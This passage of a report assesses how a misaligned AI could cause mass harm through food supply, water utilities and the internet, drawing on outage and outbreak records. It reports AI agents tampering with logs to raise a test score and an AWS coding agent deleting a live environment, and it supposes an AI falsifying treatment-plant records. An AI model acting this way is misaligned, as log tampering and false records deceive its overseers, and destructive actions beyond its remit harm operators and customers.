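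In each case, the company caused part of the disruption itself by disconnecting its systems, as at the ports. Most customers could shop elsewhere. If all the large chains in a country lost their ordering systems in the same week, shoppers couldn't switch to a competitor, but the food would still be in the warehouses, and staff could send standard loads to each shop without waiting for orders. People would probably have less varied food and a less reliable supply for a few weeks. Hunger would be most likely in places with one shop or among people who couldn't travel to another.

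### Shops without electricity

Food shops have coped well with short power cuts. After Hurricane Harvey flooded parts of Texas in 2017, researchers surveyed food retailers about what had kept them closed. The American Planning Association's *Uncovering JAPA* reports that each day without electricity led to 0.4 extra days of closure and 1.2 days of shorter opening hours. Broken supply chains had a larger effect on fresh food supplies, adding nearly eight days without fresh dairy products or bread.

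Generators are one reason shops can stay open during a power cut. According to CNA's *Retail Resilience in Puerto Rico* (2018), the manager of one large food shop found parts of its roof missing after Hurricane Maria and guessed that rain had ruined 30 per cent of the stock, but the diesel generators had started as intended.

Puerto Rico had a much longer outage than Texas. *Food supply chain resilience model for critical infrastructure collapses* reports that the island imports about 85 per cent of its food and that parts of it had no power or communications for months. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated that nearly 3,000 more people than usual had died in the six months after Hurricane Maria. That would count as mass harm, but it was not a famine. Interrupted medical care was a more common explanation for the later deaths than hunger. Ships and aircraft could also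 bring food, fuel and generators from the mainland, where the power was still on.

A power outage that began in Venezuela on 7 March 2019 affected all 23 states and lasted more than five days in most places, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *Blackouts in Venezuela*. At least 26 people died in hospitals.

More blackouts followed, and shops struggled to recover. Caracas Chronicles' *Amid the Blackouts, Remaining Businesses Barely Survive* (2019) describes a small supermarket whose generator broke down twice in three weeks. When the power returned, the voltage was too low to start the refrigerators. The March blackouts cost the country's food industry an estimated $210 million. Farms lost pumped water, and farmers sowed only a third as much rice as the year before, though the collapsing economy probably explains part of that fall.

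A generator can replace the grid for a few days before it needs more diesel, and eventually it will need a spare part. Shops can get both as long as someone outside the blackout can deliver them, but the larger the blackout, the fewer people can do so.

### A model of a long blackout

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models how food supplies would decline as an outage went on. The model combines the electric grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and workers, all of which the food supply needs. Lorries need fuel and drivers who come to work, and warehouses use the internet to exchange orders.

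The model uses system dynamics, which means it tracks how quantities build up and run down over time. In a hypothetical example, a warehouse holds ten days' sales when its deliveries fall by half. Each day it sends out a full day's food and receives half a day's, so it is empty after 20 days. Shoppers notice nothing until then, when the shops' supplies drop by half overnight. A food system can therefore look healthy for some time after it has begun to fail.

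The researchers tested the model against the Venezuelan blackouts and concluded that it could predict their effects. They then simulated two much worse events in the United States. In the first, a cyberattack severely damages the grid, which recovers within a few weeks or months. Americans would eat substantially less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if people shared food fairly.

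In the second, a nuclear weapon detonated high above the country releases an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics across most of the continental United States, and recovery takes a year. According to the model, this could cause famine. The assumption of a year has some basis, since some large grid equipment is made to order and takes 12 to 24 months to produce, according to Moersdorf and colleagues.

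The first result depends heavily on fair distribution, because a moderate shortage can kill people even when a country has enough food for everyone. If a country that normally has 3,600 kilocalories of food per person per day loses 30 per cent of it, the average falls to 2,520, which is enough to live on. But if half the population keeps using as much as before, the other half is left with 1,440 each, and many of them would starve if that continued for months.

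Venezuela is also a limited test. Its main blackout lasted days, whereas the American scenarios last from weeks to a year. Venezuelans had also been eating less for years because the country's oil income had collapsed and it could no longer afford enough imports, so it is hard to tell how much of the hunger in 2019 the power cuts caused. A model can match that episode and still be wrong about the sixth month of an outage, when stocks are gone and workers may have left the cities. ALLFED (2024) quotes an expert reviewer who praised the study as "a good example of exploratory modeling", which is a fair description.

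Still, the basic finding that duration matters has support from Ivanov's separate simulation of one company's deliveries.

The first American scenario is more relevant to a misaligned AI, because the year-long outage involves physical damage across most of the continental United States. To cause a similar outage, an AI would have to destroy equipment or, as with the ports, keep undoing repairs for months.

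### What would happen to imports?

A worldwide failure would also shrink the harvests that supply international trade. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues) estimates how much food countries would lose this way, based on trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans.

The model represents trade as a network of countries, linked by the tonnes of each crop they traded with each other in 2022. It uses the harvest losses that Moersdorf and colleagues estimated for the years after farmers' stocks run out. Each country's exports fall by the same percentage as its yields, so a country whose wheat yields drop by 30 per cent sends 30 per cent less wheat to every customer. In the model, countries can't find new suppliers.

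Most countries lose 20 to 30 per cent of their wheat imports in this model, and some in Africa and Europe lose 40 to 60 per cent. China, Turkey, Indonesia and Egypt are among the countries that lose the most wheat by weight. Rice imports typically fall by 20 to 30 per cent and soybean imports by 20 to 40 per cent. The paper's summary gives a somewhat higher range for most countries' food imports, 25 to 50 per cent.

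The researchers also checked whether countries would end up trading in different groups. They compared each country's group before the catastrophe, A, with its group afterwards, A′, using a measure called the Jaccard distance:

d = 1 − |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|

The top of the fraction is the number of countries in both groups, and the bottom is the number in either. If a group starts with four members, loses one and gains one, three countries are in both groups and five are in either, so the distance is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. The distance ranges from 0 for an unchanged group to 1 for an entirely different one. After a global loss of infrastructure, most countries' wheat groups barely change, but a few countries, including the United Kingdom, Ireland and Iran, move to completely different groups. Most importers would therefore be buying less wheat from the same countries as before.

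For comparison, the team modelled a nuclear war between India and Pakistan in which smoke blocks sunlight. Most countries then lose 50 to 100 per cent of their food imports. The cold ruins harvests in several of the biggest exporting countries, whereas the loss of industry reduces yields more evenly around the world.

This comparison leaves out the most distinctive effect of losing infrastructure, the disruption of transport. The model assumes that ships, trains and lorries keep running, even though the world has lost much of its industry and fuel production in this scenario. The infrastructure failure looks like the milder disaster in these results, but Jehn and colleagues say that including transport could make it the worse of the two.

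The model also leaves out export bans. A country might grow 100 million tonnes of wheat, eat 60 million and export 40 million. If its harvest fell by 30 per cent, the model would cut its exports by 30 per cent, to 28 million tonnes. But if its government fed its own people first, it would keep 60 million of the 70 million tonnes harvested and export only 10 million, a fall of 75 per cent. Governments have often restricted exports during much smaller shortages. The researchers therefore describe their results as the minimum change to expect from the fall in yields, unless people find other ways to produce food.

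### Could everyone eat without industry?

Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) were far more hopeful in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*. They modelled how much food the world would lose if electricity and industry failed everywhere, then added up what people could do about it. People could waste less food and eat crops that now go to animals and biofuel. They could use wood from landfills for energy and as a source of phosphorus and potassium. Farmers could plant far more legumes, such as beans, which add nitrogen to the soil.

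By this calculation, those measures would be enough to feed everyone. Planting more land, fishing from wind-powered ships and extracting calories from crop residues could feed everyone several times over. In a companion study, *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (2016), Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues concluded that nearly everyone could also have basic water, shelter, medicine and transport in the short and medium term.

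A rough check suggests that the claim about food is physically plausible. The world harvests about 3,000 million tonnes of cereals a year. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate long-run losses of 35 per cent for rice and 48 per cent for wheat and maize. If all other cereals also fell by 48 per cent, about 1,630 million tonnes would remain. Humanity would need about 1,870 million tonnes to live on grain alone. The remaining cereals could supply almost 90 per cent of that minimum, and soybeans, potatoes, cassava and other crops could probably cover the rest. Nearly all of this food would have to go to people, which would mean slaughtering most livestock.

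But even if enough food existed, people would have to organise its use in time. Before the planting season, farmers would need bean seed and news that they should change crops. Somebody would have to take grain from livestock owners and get it to hungry people in other regions, without telephones or much fuel. In 2021, Sri Lanka couldn't replace its imported fertiliser within one season, even though it still had electricity, lorries and a functioning government.

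The studies reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions.

| Study | What fails | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blouin and colleagues, cyberattack | The US grid | Recovery within weeks or months, and fair sharing | Much less food, but probably enough for everyone |
| Blouin and colleagues, nuclear pulse | The grid in most of the continental US | Recovery takes a year | Possible famine |
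| Jehn and colleagues | Industry worldwide | Trade continues, with no export bans | Most countries lose up to half their food imports |
| Cole and colleagues | Industry worldwide | People change what they grow and eat | Enough food for everyone |

The first few months of a worldwide failure would probably be the hardest, because new crops would not be ready and people would depend on stored food that had to be delivered. The assumption about transport matters most at this stage, since people in a city can't eat grain that is 500 kilometres away. One substitute for diesel is wood gasification, which heats wood to make a gas that can run an engine. ALLFED has studied it as a way to power tractors and lorries, but it would be useful only if people could convert enough vehicles before the cities ran out of food.

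These three studies of food supply are not independent. David Denkenberger, who co-wrote all three, also co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that campaigns for governments to prepare for such catastrophes. ALLFED depends on donations, and its case is strongest if a disaster would be terrible without preparation and survivable with it, which is roughly what the studies together find.

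That is a reason for other groups to test the models, but not a reason to dismiss them. The papers state openly what they leave out, and ALLFED also publishes results that weaken the case for alarm. One of its 2024 studies found that even a severe solar storm would cut off power to at most 1 per cent of people in Europe and North America, and that solar storms were very unlikely to cause a global catastrophe.

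### Food that people can't buy

Estimates of how much food exists can leave out the main cause of a famine. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Amartya Sen argued that people often starve because they lose their means of getting food, even when there is enough of it around them. He used the term "entitlement" for the food and other goods that a person can legally obtain. People may grow their food, buy it with wages, trade something for it or receive it from the state. If all of these fail at once, people starve even if there is food in the warehouses.

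Sen's best-known example is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between two and three million people. By his calculation, Bengal had only about 5 per cent less food than the average for the previous five years, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice much faster than the wages of farm labourers, who could no longer afford it. Some historians think that Sen relied on poor harvest figures and that crop disease had caused a larger shortage than he believed. But his argument can also apply to famines with a shortage, because he wanted to explain who dies, which a shortage alone can't do.

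Venezuela is a current example of people losing access to food. After two earthquakes struck the country on 24 June 2026, FEWS NET (2026), a famine warning service, expected hunger in the worst-affected areas to reach "crisis", the third of five levels. It attributed the hunger among poor families there to lost income, damaged property, medical bills, high inflation and the deaths of relatives who had earned money. In the rest of the country, many people were short of food because they had little money to spend.

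An AI that interrupted payments or wages for weeks could cause hunger even if farms, ports and lorries kept working and shops were full. Most people in cities buy their food, often with a card, and card payments need electricity and communications. In 2019, the Venezuelan supermarket described in Caracas Chronicles lost sales partly because of telecommunications trouble, at a time when cash was so scarce that many people paid by card.

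Such hunger would be easier to prevent than hunger caused by a physical shortage. Shops could give credit, and governments could hand out food or cash. But people who were already poor would have the least food and money saved while they waited for help, and a government that had lost its own communications might not know where they were.

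## What would happen if water treatment failed?

A water utility takes water from a river, lake or well, makes it safe to drink, and pumps it to customers through pipes. Many towns also store treated water in towers. A tower stands higher than the buildings it serves, so gravity keeps their taps running for a while after the pumps stop. Separate pipes carry sewage to a plant that cleans it and releases it into a river or the sea.

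If pumps stop, customers may not notice until stored water runs low. Pressure then drops, usually on hills and upper floors first. Firefighters can't get enough water from hydrants, so fires they would normally contain can spread. Toilets stop flushing. Hospitals have trouble cleaning instruments and may have to send kidney patients elsewhere, because one dialysis session uses more than 100 litres of purified water. Disease follows over the next days and weeks, as people drink from unsafe sources and wash their hands less.

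People can survive on far less water than they normally use. An American uses about 300 litres a day at home, whereas aid agencies plan for roughly 15 litres per person in an emergency. At that rate, a city of 500,000 people would need 7.5 million litres a day, or 250 loads for a tanker that carries 30,000 litres. A rich country could probably supply one city this way but would struggle to supply fifty.

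A utility can also fail by delivering unsafe water. Contaminated water can look normal, so people keep drinking it until someone warns them. Boiling it then usually protects them from germs. *Economic Assessment of Waterborne Outbreak of Cryptosporidiosis* (Chyzheuskaya, Cormican and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2007 outbreak in western Ireland, when 120,432 people lived under a boil-water notice for 158 days. Laboratories confirmed only 242 cases, though an unknown number went unrecorded.

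### When nobody knew the water was unsafe

The largest recorded outbreak from drinking water in the United States happened in Milwaukee in 1993, when one of the city's two treatment plants failed to filter out *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea. The plant's water was unusually cloudy from 23 March until the city shut the plant down on 9 April, according to *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (1994). Investigators estimated from telephone surveys that 403,000 people fell ill, a quarter of the area's population. They concluded that neither the water-quality standards nor routine patient testing had been good enough to detect the outbreak.

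Most victims of the 1993 Milwaukee outbreak recovered at home. About 4,400 went to hospital and an estimated 69 died, mostly people with AIDS, according to *Costs of Illness in the 1993 Waterborne Cryptosporidium Outbreak, Milwaukee, Wisconsin* (Corso, Kramer and colleagues, 2003). The outbreak cost $96.2 million, two-thirds of it in lost work. *Cryptosporidiosis-associated mortality following a massive waterborne outbreak in Milwaukee, Wisconsin* (Hoxie, Davis and colleagues, 1997) found the infection listed on 54 death certificates from the two years after the outbreak, compared with 4 from the two years before. Effective HIV treatment arrived a few years after the outbreak, so a similar one in a rich country would probably kill fewer people today.

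The Milwaukee outbreak was also exceptionally large. *The history of cryptosporidiosis* counts at least 895 waterborne outbreaks of the parasite worldwide between 1984 and 2022, with more than 600,000 estimated cases. Milwaukee may account for about two-thirds of those cases.

A much smaller outbreak killed a larger share of the people exposed. In May 2000, heavy rain washed cattle manure into a well that supplied Walkerton, a Canadian town of 4,800 people. More than 2,300 fell ill and seven died. *When Water Quality Crises Drive Change* reports that those who fell ill later had a higher risk of high blood pressure, kidney problems and heart disease.

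The best account of the Walkerton outbreak is the *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002), by the judge who led the official investigation. On 17 May, a laboratory told the utility's manager that samples contained dangerous bacteria. On 19 May, health officials asked the manager whether anything was wrong with the water, and he assured them it was fine. The officials grew suspicious and on 21 May told residents to boil their water, but they did not see the test results until 23 May. O'Connor found that a warning on 19 May would have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses, and that the government should have required laboratories to report bad results directly to health officials.

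Walkerton's staff had also been recording invented readings for more than 20 years. An AI running a treatment plant might falsify its records too; in 2026, OpenAI's agents tampered with logs to get a better test score. Independent laboratory tests would help protect against a dishonest operator, human or AI, as long as the results went straight to someone who could warn the public.

### When the taps ran dry

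In Jackson, the capital of Mississippi, the main problem in 2022 was the loss of supply. More than 12 inches of rain fell across the region in late August, and flooding overwhelmed the main treatment plant. On 29 August, as many as 180,000 people in the area lost access to clean drinking water, according to Grist. Many had too little water to flush a toilet.

The flood knocked out a water system that was already failing. ABC News' *Water crisis in Mississippi capital developed during failures in oversight, watchdog says* reports that Jackson issued more than 750 boil-water notices between 2016 and 2020, or about three a week. In early 2021, a cold snap left thousands of people with little or no running water for weeks. The Hill's *EPA faults Mississippi state communications on water risks ahead of Jackson crisis* reports that the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency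 (EPA) later found that the state's annual inspections had not properly recorded the system's faults.

The National Guard helped hand out drinking water in Jackson in 2021, and the state distributed free bottled water in 2022. The city's outage is not known to have caused many deaths, probably because the surrounding region still had water, power and open roads. Mississippi Public Broadcasting's *Federal watchdog says state health department contributed to Jackson water crisis* notes that officials lifted the boil-water advisory before water pressure had fully recovered.

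| Event | Harm | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, 1993 | About 403,000 ill and 69 dead (Corso and colleagues) | 17 days of poor water | The city shut the plant |
| Walkerton, 2000 | More than 2,300 ill and 7 dead (O’Connor) | More than six months under a boil-water advisory | Repairs, a new filtration plant and independent tests |
| Jackson, 2022 | Up to 180,000 people without clean water (Grist) | Days with little or no water, then weeks of low pressure | Emergency repairs |

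Walkerton's recovery took the longest because officials had to be sure that the water was clean and would stay clean before they could end the emergency. They tested water from 30 sites, repeated the tests a day later, and lifted the advisory only in December (WaterWorld, 2000).

### What intruders have done so far

The known cyberattacks on water utilities have done far less harm than these three events, none of which was a cyberattack. The most famous one may not have been an attack either. In February 2021, a Florida sheriff announced that an intruder had tried to make the water in Oldsmar dangerous, and that an operator had reversed the change within minutes. No customers were harmed. Two years later, the former city manager called it a non-event and probably an employee's mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion.

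The 2023 intrusion at Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, is better established. According to Fortune (2024), a group linked to Iran made the utility's equipment display anti-Israel messages, and staff had to switch a pump from remote to manual control.

The July 2026 attacks were much wider. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) knows of more than 100 water systems that hackers targeted that month (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA*). Rob Lee, head of the industrial security firm Dragos, told McLaughlin (2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*) that he couldn't recall another attack that had disrupted operations at so many places at once.

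Most customers were barely affected. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, workers found a stopped pump, took manual control of it and had the plant running again in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Nobody lost water, because the town's tower usually holds about two days' supply. Two New Jersey utilities also switched to manual operation without interrupting service, according to My9NJ's *New Jersey water departments targeted in cyber incidents; systems now secured* (2026). Michigan said all nine of its affected systems were operating safely.

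The effects were more noticeable elsewhere. Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told people to boil their water after a pumping station failed. Some utilities lost pressure or had flooding, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, but officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe.

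These outcomes show that many utilities can recover quickly from a simple attack. They are weaker evidence of how well utilities would recover from an attacker who wants to cause lasting harm, because the July hackers may not have tried to. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told McLaughlin that the attacks looked like a warning from Iran, and another expert thought someone was testing what they could do. The August warning about AI-written hacking programs suggests that similar waves of attacks could become easier to launch.

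### How well defended are American utilities?

The United States has nearly 144,000 public water systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). About 49,500 of them supply the same homes all year and together serve 324 million people. The rest supply places such as schools and campsites.

The number of water systems hit in a wave of attacks is a poor guide to the number of people at risk. Small systems, which serve no more than 3,300 people each, make up 81 per cent of the systems that supply homes but serve only 7 per cent of the population. They average about 570 people each, so a hundred of them would serve roughly 57,000 people, fewer than Jackson's system does.

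Larger water systems must assess the risks they face, including risks to their computers, and write an emergency plan. More than 70 per cent of the systems that EPA inspected between September 2023 and its 2024 enforcement notice were violating basic parts of this requirement. The inspected systems may not be typical, and a missing plan doesn't prove that a utility's computers are easy to break into. In a separate 2024 assessment, EPA's inspector general examined computer security directly at 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people, and found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them. Those 97 serve about 26.6 million people.

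Small utilities don't have to make these assessments, and many would have trouble acting on them. McLaughlin spoke to a worker in Cavendish, Vermont, one of only two people running the town's water and sewage systems. In 2023, EPA tried to make states check utilities' cybersecurity during routine inspections, but according to Sabin, it dropped the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups.

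Utilities can get help with cybersecurity, but not on the scale of the problem. The Water Watch Center, which opened in August 2026 to support small utilities, had heard from more than 100 systems by late November (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). The National Association of Water Companies, a trade body for private utilities, says that more than 90 per cent of its members have full cybersecurity plans but that many other utilities lack even basic protections (NAWC, 2026). The association has an interest in making its members look good, but the official findings support its claim about other utilities.

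### Could many utilities fail at once?

The main protection against a national water failure is that the country has no national water network. An attack on a high-voltage power line can affect several states, but the Congressional Research Service notes that trouble at one water utility normally stays in one community. Utilities aren't completely separate, since one town's sewage can flow downriver to the next town's treatment plant. Some utilities also serve millions of people, so a local failure could still be a disaster.

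Utilities also differ in age, size and how much they automate, and an attacker can't interfere remotely with equipment that has no remote control. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept remote-control technology out of his own system because it would cost too much to keep secure.

But separate utilities often buy from the same companies, so one problem could disrupt many of them at once. In October 2026, a suspected cyber incident at CUSI, which handles bills for utilities, disrupted payments in Texas, Illinois, California and Colorado (Topping, 2026, *Suspected cyber incident at CUSI disrupts utility bill payments*). Customers paid by cash or cheque instead. Shared industrial equipment is a more serious concern than shared billing. According to McLaughlin, utilities and other industries rely on the same ageing technology, which is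 hard to replace or repair.

Working by hand might not be enough in a long or widespread failure. Braham's staff had only one plant to restart and had water in reserve. A large city has many more sites to visit, and a town with two operators can't keep people on duty day and night for a month. Treatment also uses supplies that arrive by lorry, so a long disruption to freight could eventually make water unsafe even if every pump worked.

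Past outbreaks give a rough idea of how many people unsafe water could kill on a larger scale. In Milwaukee, about 43 people died for every million living in the area. In Walkerton, the rate was about 1,460 per million, though a rate based on seven deaths is very uncertain. If unsafe water reached 10 million people, about 430 would die at Milwaukee's rate and about 15,000 at Walkerton's. Either toll would be mass harm, but both are far below the millions of deaths in Chin's definition of catastrophe.

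To reach 10 million people, an AI would probably have to make the water unsafe at many utilities without anyone noticing for days. That seems unlikely, because the first cluster of illness would lead health officials elsewhere to test their water and warn the public. Cutting off the supply would be harder to hide, and the utilities' staff would start repairs within hours. As with the ports, though, there might be too few specialists to repair hundreds of sites at once, so national harm would be difficult but possible.

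Death tolls could be higher where people are already hungry and medical care is poor. Yemen, where war had damaged water and sewage systems, had about 2.5 million suspected cases of cholera and nearly 4,000 deaths between 2016 and 2021. Rich countries could face some of the same conditions if the power failed for months, which could stop pumps at thousands of water utilities that nobody had attacked.

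## Could the internet fail across whole countries or the world?

The internet is made up of tens of thousands of separate networks that pass data to one another under shared rules. Phone companies, universities, governments and businesses run them, and nobody is in charge of all of them. American water utilities are also independent, but few of their pipes connect, whereas a mistake at one internet company can affect people on other continents within minutes.

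### What has to work before a page loads

When a pharmacist in Kenya looks up a prescription on a website, the request depends on cables, routing between networks, the domain name system, a cloud company's computers and the software on the pharmacist's machine. If any of these fails, the page may not load.

More than 500 cables on the seabed carry nearly all the data that travels between continents. Anchors, fishing gear and earthquakes damage them well over a hundred times a year, but the public usually doesn't notice because the data is rerouted through other cables. Some islands and poorer countries have only one or two, and few ships can repair cables. In January 2022, a volcanic eruption cut the only cable linking Tonga to the rest of the world, and reconnecting the main island took about five weeks.

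Machines called routers choose a path for the data. Each network announces which addresses it can reach, and neighbouring networks pass this information on. A large network connects to many others, so traffic can usually go around a broken one. But if a network stops making announcements by mistake, it can't be reached from the rest of the internet, even if all its computers are running. In many countries, two or three companies connect most home and mobile users, so these users have fewer alternatives.

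The domain name system turns a website's name into the numerical address that routers use. Twelve organisations run its root servers, with copies at well over a thousand sites, so losing all of them at once is very unlikely. But a company may keep the records for its own names with a single supplier, and if those records vanish, customers can't find the company online.

Many large websites run on computers rented from a cloud company. Many also use a content-delivery company, which keeps copies of pages close to readers and filters out hostile traffic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google together supply roughly 60 per cent of the world's cloud services, and about a fifth of websites use one content-delivery company, Cloudflare. These firms have spare machines in many places, and AWS alone has 39 geographic regions, but a spare machine doesn't help if it runs the same faulty software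 as the machine it replaces.

Software updates have the least duplication. A computer normally accepts changes to a program only from the program's maker, which may serve hundreds of millions of machines. A careful company sends an update to a few machines first and stops if they crash.

### The largest outages so far

Each of these outages began with a mistake or a hidden fault at the company that ran the service or supplied the software.

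| Outage | Cause | Reach | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | Mistake during maintenance | Billions of users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | About 6 hours |
| Rogers, July 2022 | Mistake during a network upgrade | More than 12 million people in Canada | About a day |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | About 8.5 million Windows computers | About 10 days for nearly all machines |
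| AWS, October 2025 | Fault in automated management of names | Thousands of companies' services | About 15 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Internal change that made a file too large | Many large websites, including X and ChatGPT | About 3 hours for most traffic |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Hidden defect that appeared under heavy load | Email and office software worldwide | About 24 hours |

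Engineers usually ended these outages within a day or so because they only had to find the fault and reverse or work around it. The CrowdStrike outage took longer to fix. The company withdrew its update after about 80 minutes, but computers that had already installed it crashed whenever they started, and people had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled fewer than 1 per cent of Windows machines.

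Repairs also take longer when engineers depend on the network they are trying to fix. Facebook's staff couldn't reach their equipment remotely because their tools used the same network, so the company had to send people into its data centres. At Rogers, the failure cut engineers off from the controls they needed, and many of them also relied on Rogers for phone service.

The Microsoft outage is the largest of 2026. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it left 450 million users without email for nearly a day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a Windows defect and three conditions that the system could normally have handled. Some servers were off for maintenance, Microsoft had moved traffic from its Teams software onto the rest, and North America was at its busiest. Servers began to freeze, and the system automatically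 sent their traffic elsewhere.

Spiker (2026) reports in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* that, at the worst point of the outage, more than 80 per cent of the servers in an important part of the network had stopped responding. The defect had been present worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. Microsoft's tests had missed it because they used less powerful machines and a different mix of traffic.

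Microsoft's skilled staff and plentiful money did not guarantee a quick repair when it had an outage. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) describes engineers exchanging more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats, with the information they needed scattered across several systems. Microsoft now aims to resolve such incidents worldwide within an hour.

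The year's other large cloud outages mostly had similar causes. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, blames software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems more than cyberattacks. In February, an automatic clean-up job at Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' addresses from the internet, causing a six-hour outage. In July, the accidental removal of network routes disrupted Microsoft's cloud services in the western United States for five hours, according to Cooter (2026), in *Microsoft's Californian outage*.

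In March, wartime drone strikes on AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain caused an outage. Engineers couldn't fix the structural damage by undoing a software change, so customers had to move their work to data centres elsewhere. They couldn't have done this if those data centres had failed too.

### When the repair causes the outage

The Microsoft failure was the first of several that November. The next day, a router problem interrupted the US Federal Aviation Administration's radar data and communications with aircraft, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. Several large banks, Apple, United Airlines and the National Security Agency also had outages within a week. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) concludes that the outages were probably unconnected.

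Tangermann (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* that US officials ruled out cyberattacks, though the homeland security secretary said he was 98 per cent confident. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, offered another explanation, which was that AI models had found thousands of software flaws and companies were installing patches to fix them on a much larger scale than before.

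The evidence that security patches caused the outages is stronger for some outages than for others. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches. Microsoft, by contrast, blames a defect that it introduced in July. The FAA's problem was a router, and nobody has publicly tied it to a security patch. Tangermann's headline overstates AI's role, because people decided how quickly to fix the flaws that AI found.

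Delaying a security fix is also dangerous, because attackers can use the flaw until it is fixed. According to Claims Journal, a Microsoft executive complained in a memo that an urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach every server, and wanted the most urgent security fixes to arrive within an hour. But if a fix reaches every server within an hour, engineers have little time to notice that it is faulty. Cloudflare had this problem in December 2025, when a change meant to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw disrupted part of its network for about 25 minutes.

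AI can therefore make outages more common even if it does exactly what people asked. The same pressure would make a misaligned AI harder to deal with, because defenders would have to choose between leaving flaws unpatched and installing rushed repairs.

### Outages involving AI agents

AI agents have played a part in some outages, though operators and journalists disagree about how large a part. In December 2025, AWS engineers used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to change a live system. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour outage that mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which followed an original report in the Financial Times. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the Financial Times counted at least two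 such outages and found that the tools had an operator's permissions and could make changes without a second person's approval.

Amazon blames user error, saying that someone had given a role the wrong permissions and that this could have caused the same trouble with any tool or a manual change. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region, and no customers asked about it. Amazon calls the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

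The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to. The wrong permissions would explain how Kiro was able to delete the system, but not why it did. If the press account is right, this was a small case of misalignment, like that of the coding agent that wiped a company's database. The harm was tiny because of what Kiro had access to. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

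A second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping website, which had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. One lasted six hours and locked shoppers out of the checkout. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites press reports that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents over several months, and that someone deleted the mention of AI before a meeting about the incidents.

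Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool took from an outdated internal page, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The deleted reference suggests some staff suspected AI played a larger role, but a suspicion in a draft is weak evidence. Amazon also has a commercial interest in defending the AI tools it sells.

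Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, points out that the October 2025 AWS outage came from ordinary automation rather than AI. A race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which processes finish, erased the address of a database service in one region, and the disruption spread to other AWS services. Microsoft says AI agents did not cause its November 2026 outage either.

Smaller failures seem to be common. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. The figure doesn't show how serious those outages were.

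Agents could cause larger outages as companies give them more control. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, argues that a proposal to make agents the first to respond when a live system fails amounts to automating control of the system with some of the most complex software ever built. An agent that misread a fault could make it worse before anyone checked. Microsoft plans to use agents to help engineers diagnose faults, which is less risky if people still decide what to change.

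### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps a card number secret when it is sent to an online shop and lets a computer check that an update comes from the right company. Otherwise unrelated companies may rely on the same cryptography, so a weakness in it could affect them all.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers.

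The companies had already told the US government, which gave conflicting assessments. On 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while a joint notice from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be right if the danger is serious but not immediate. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

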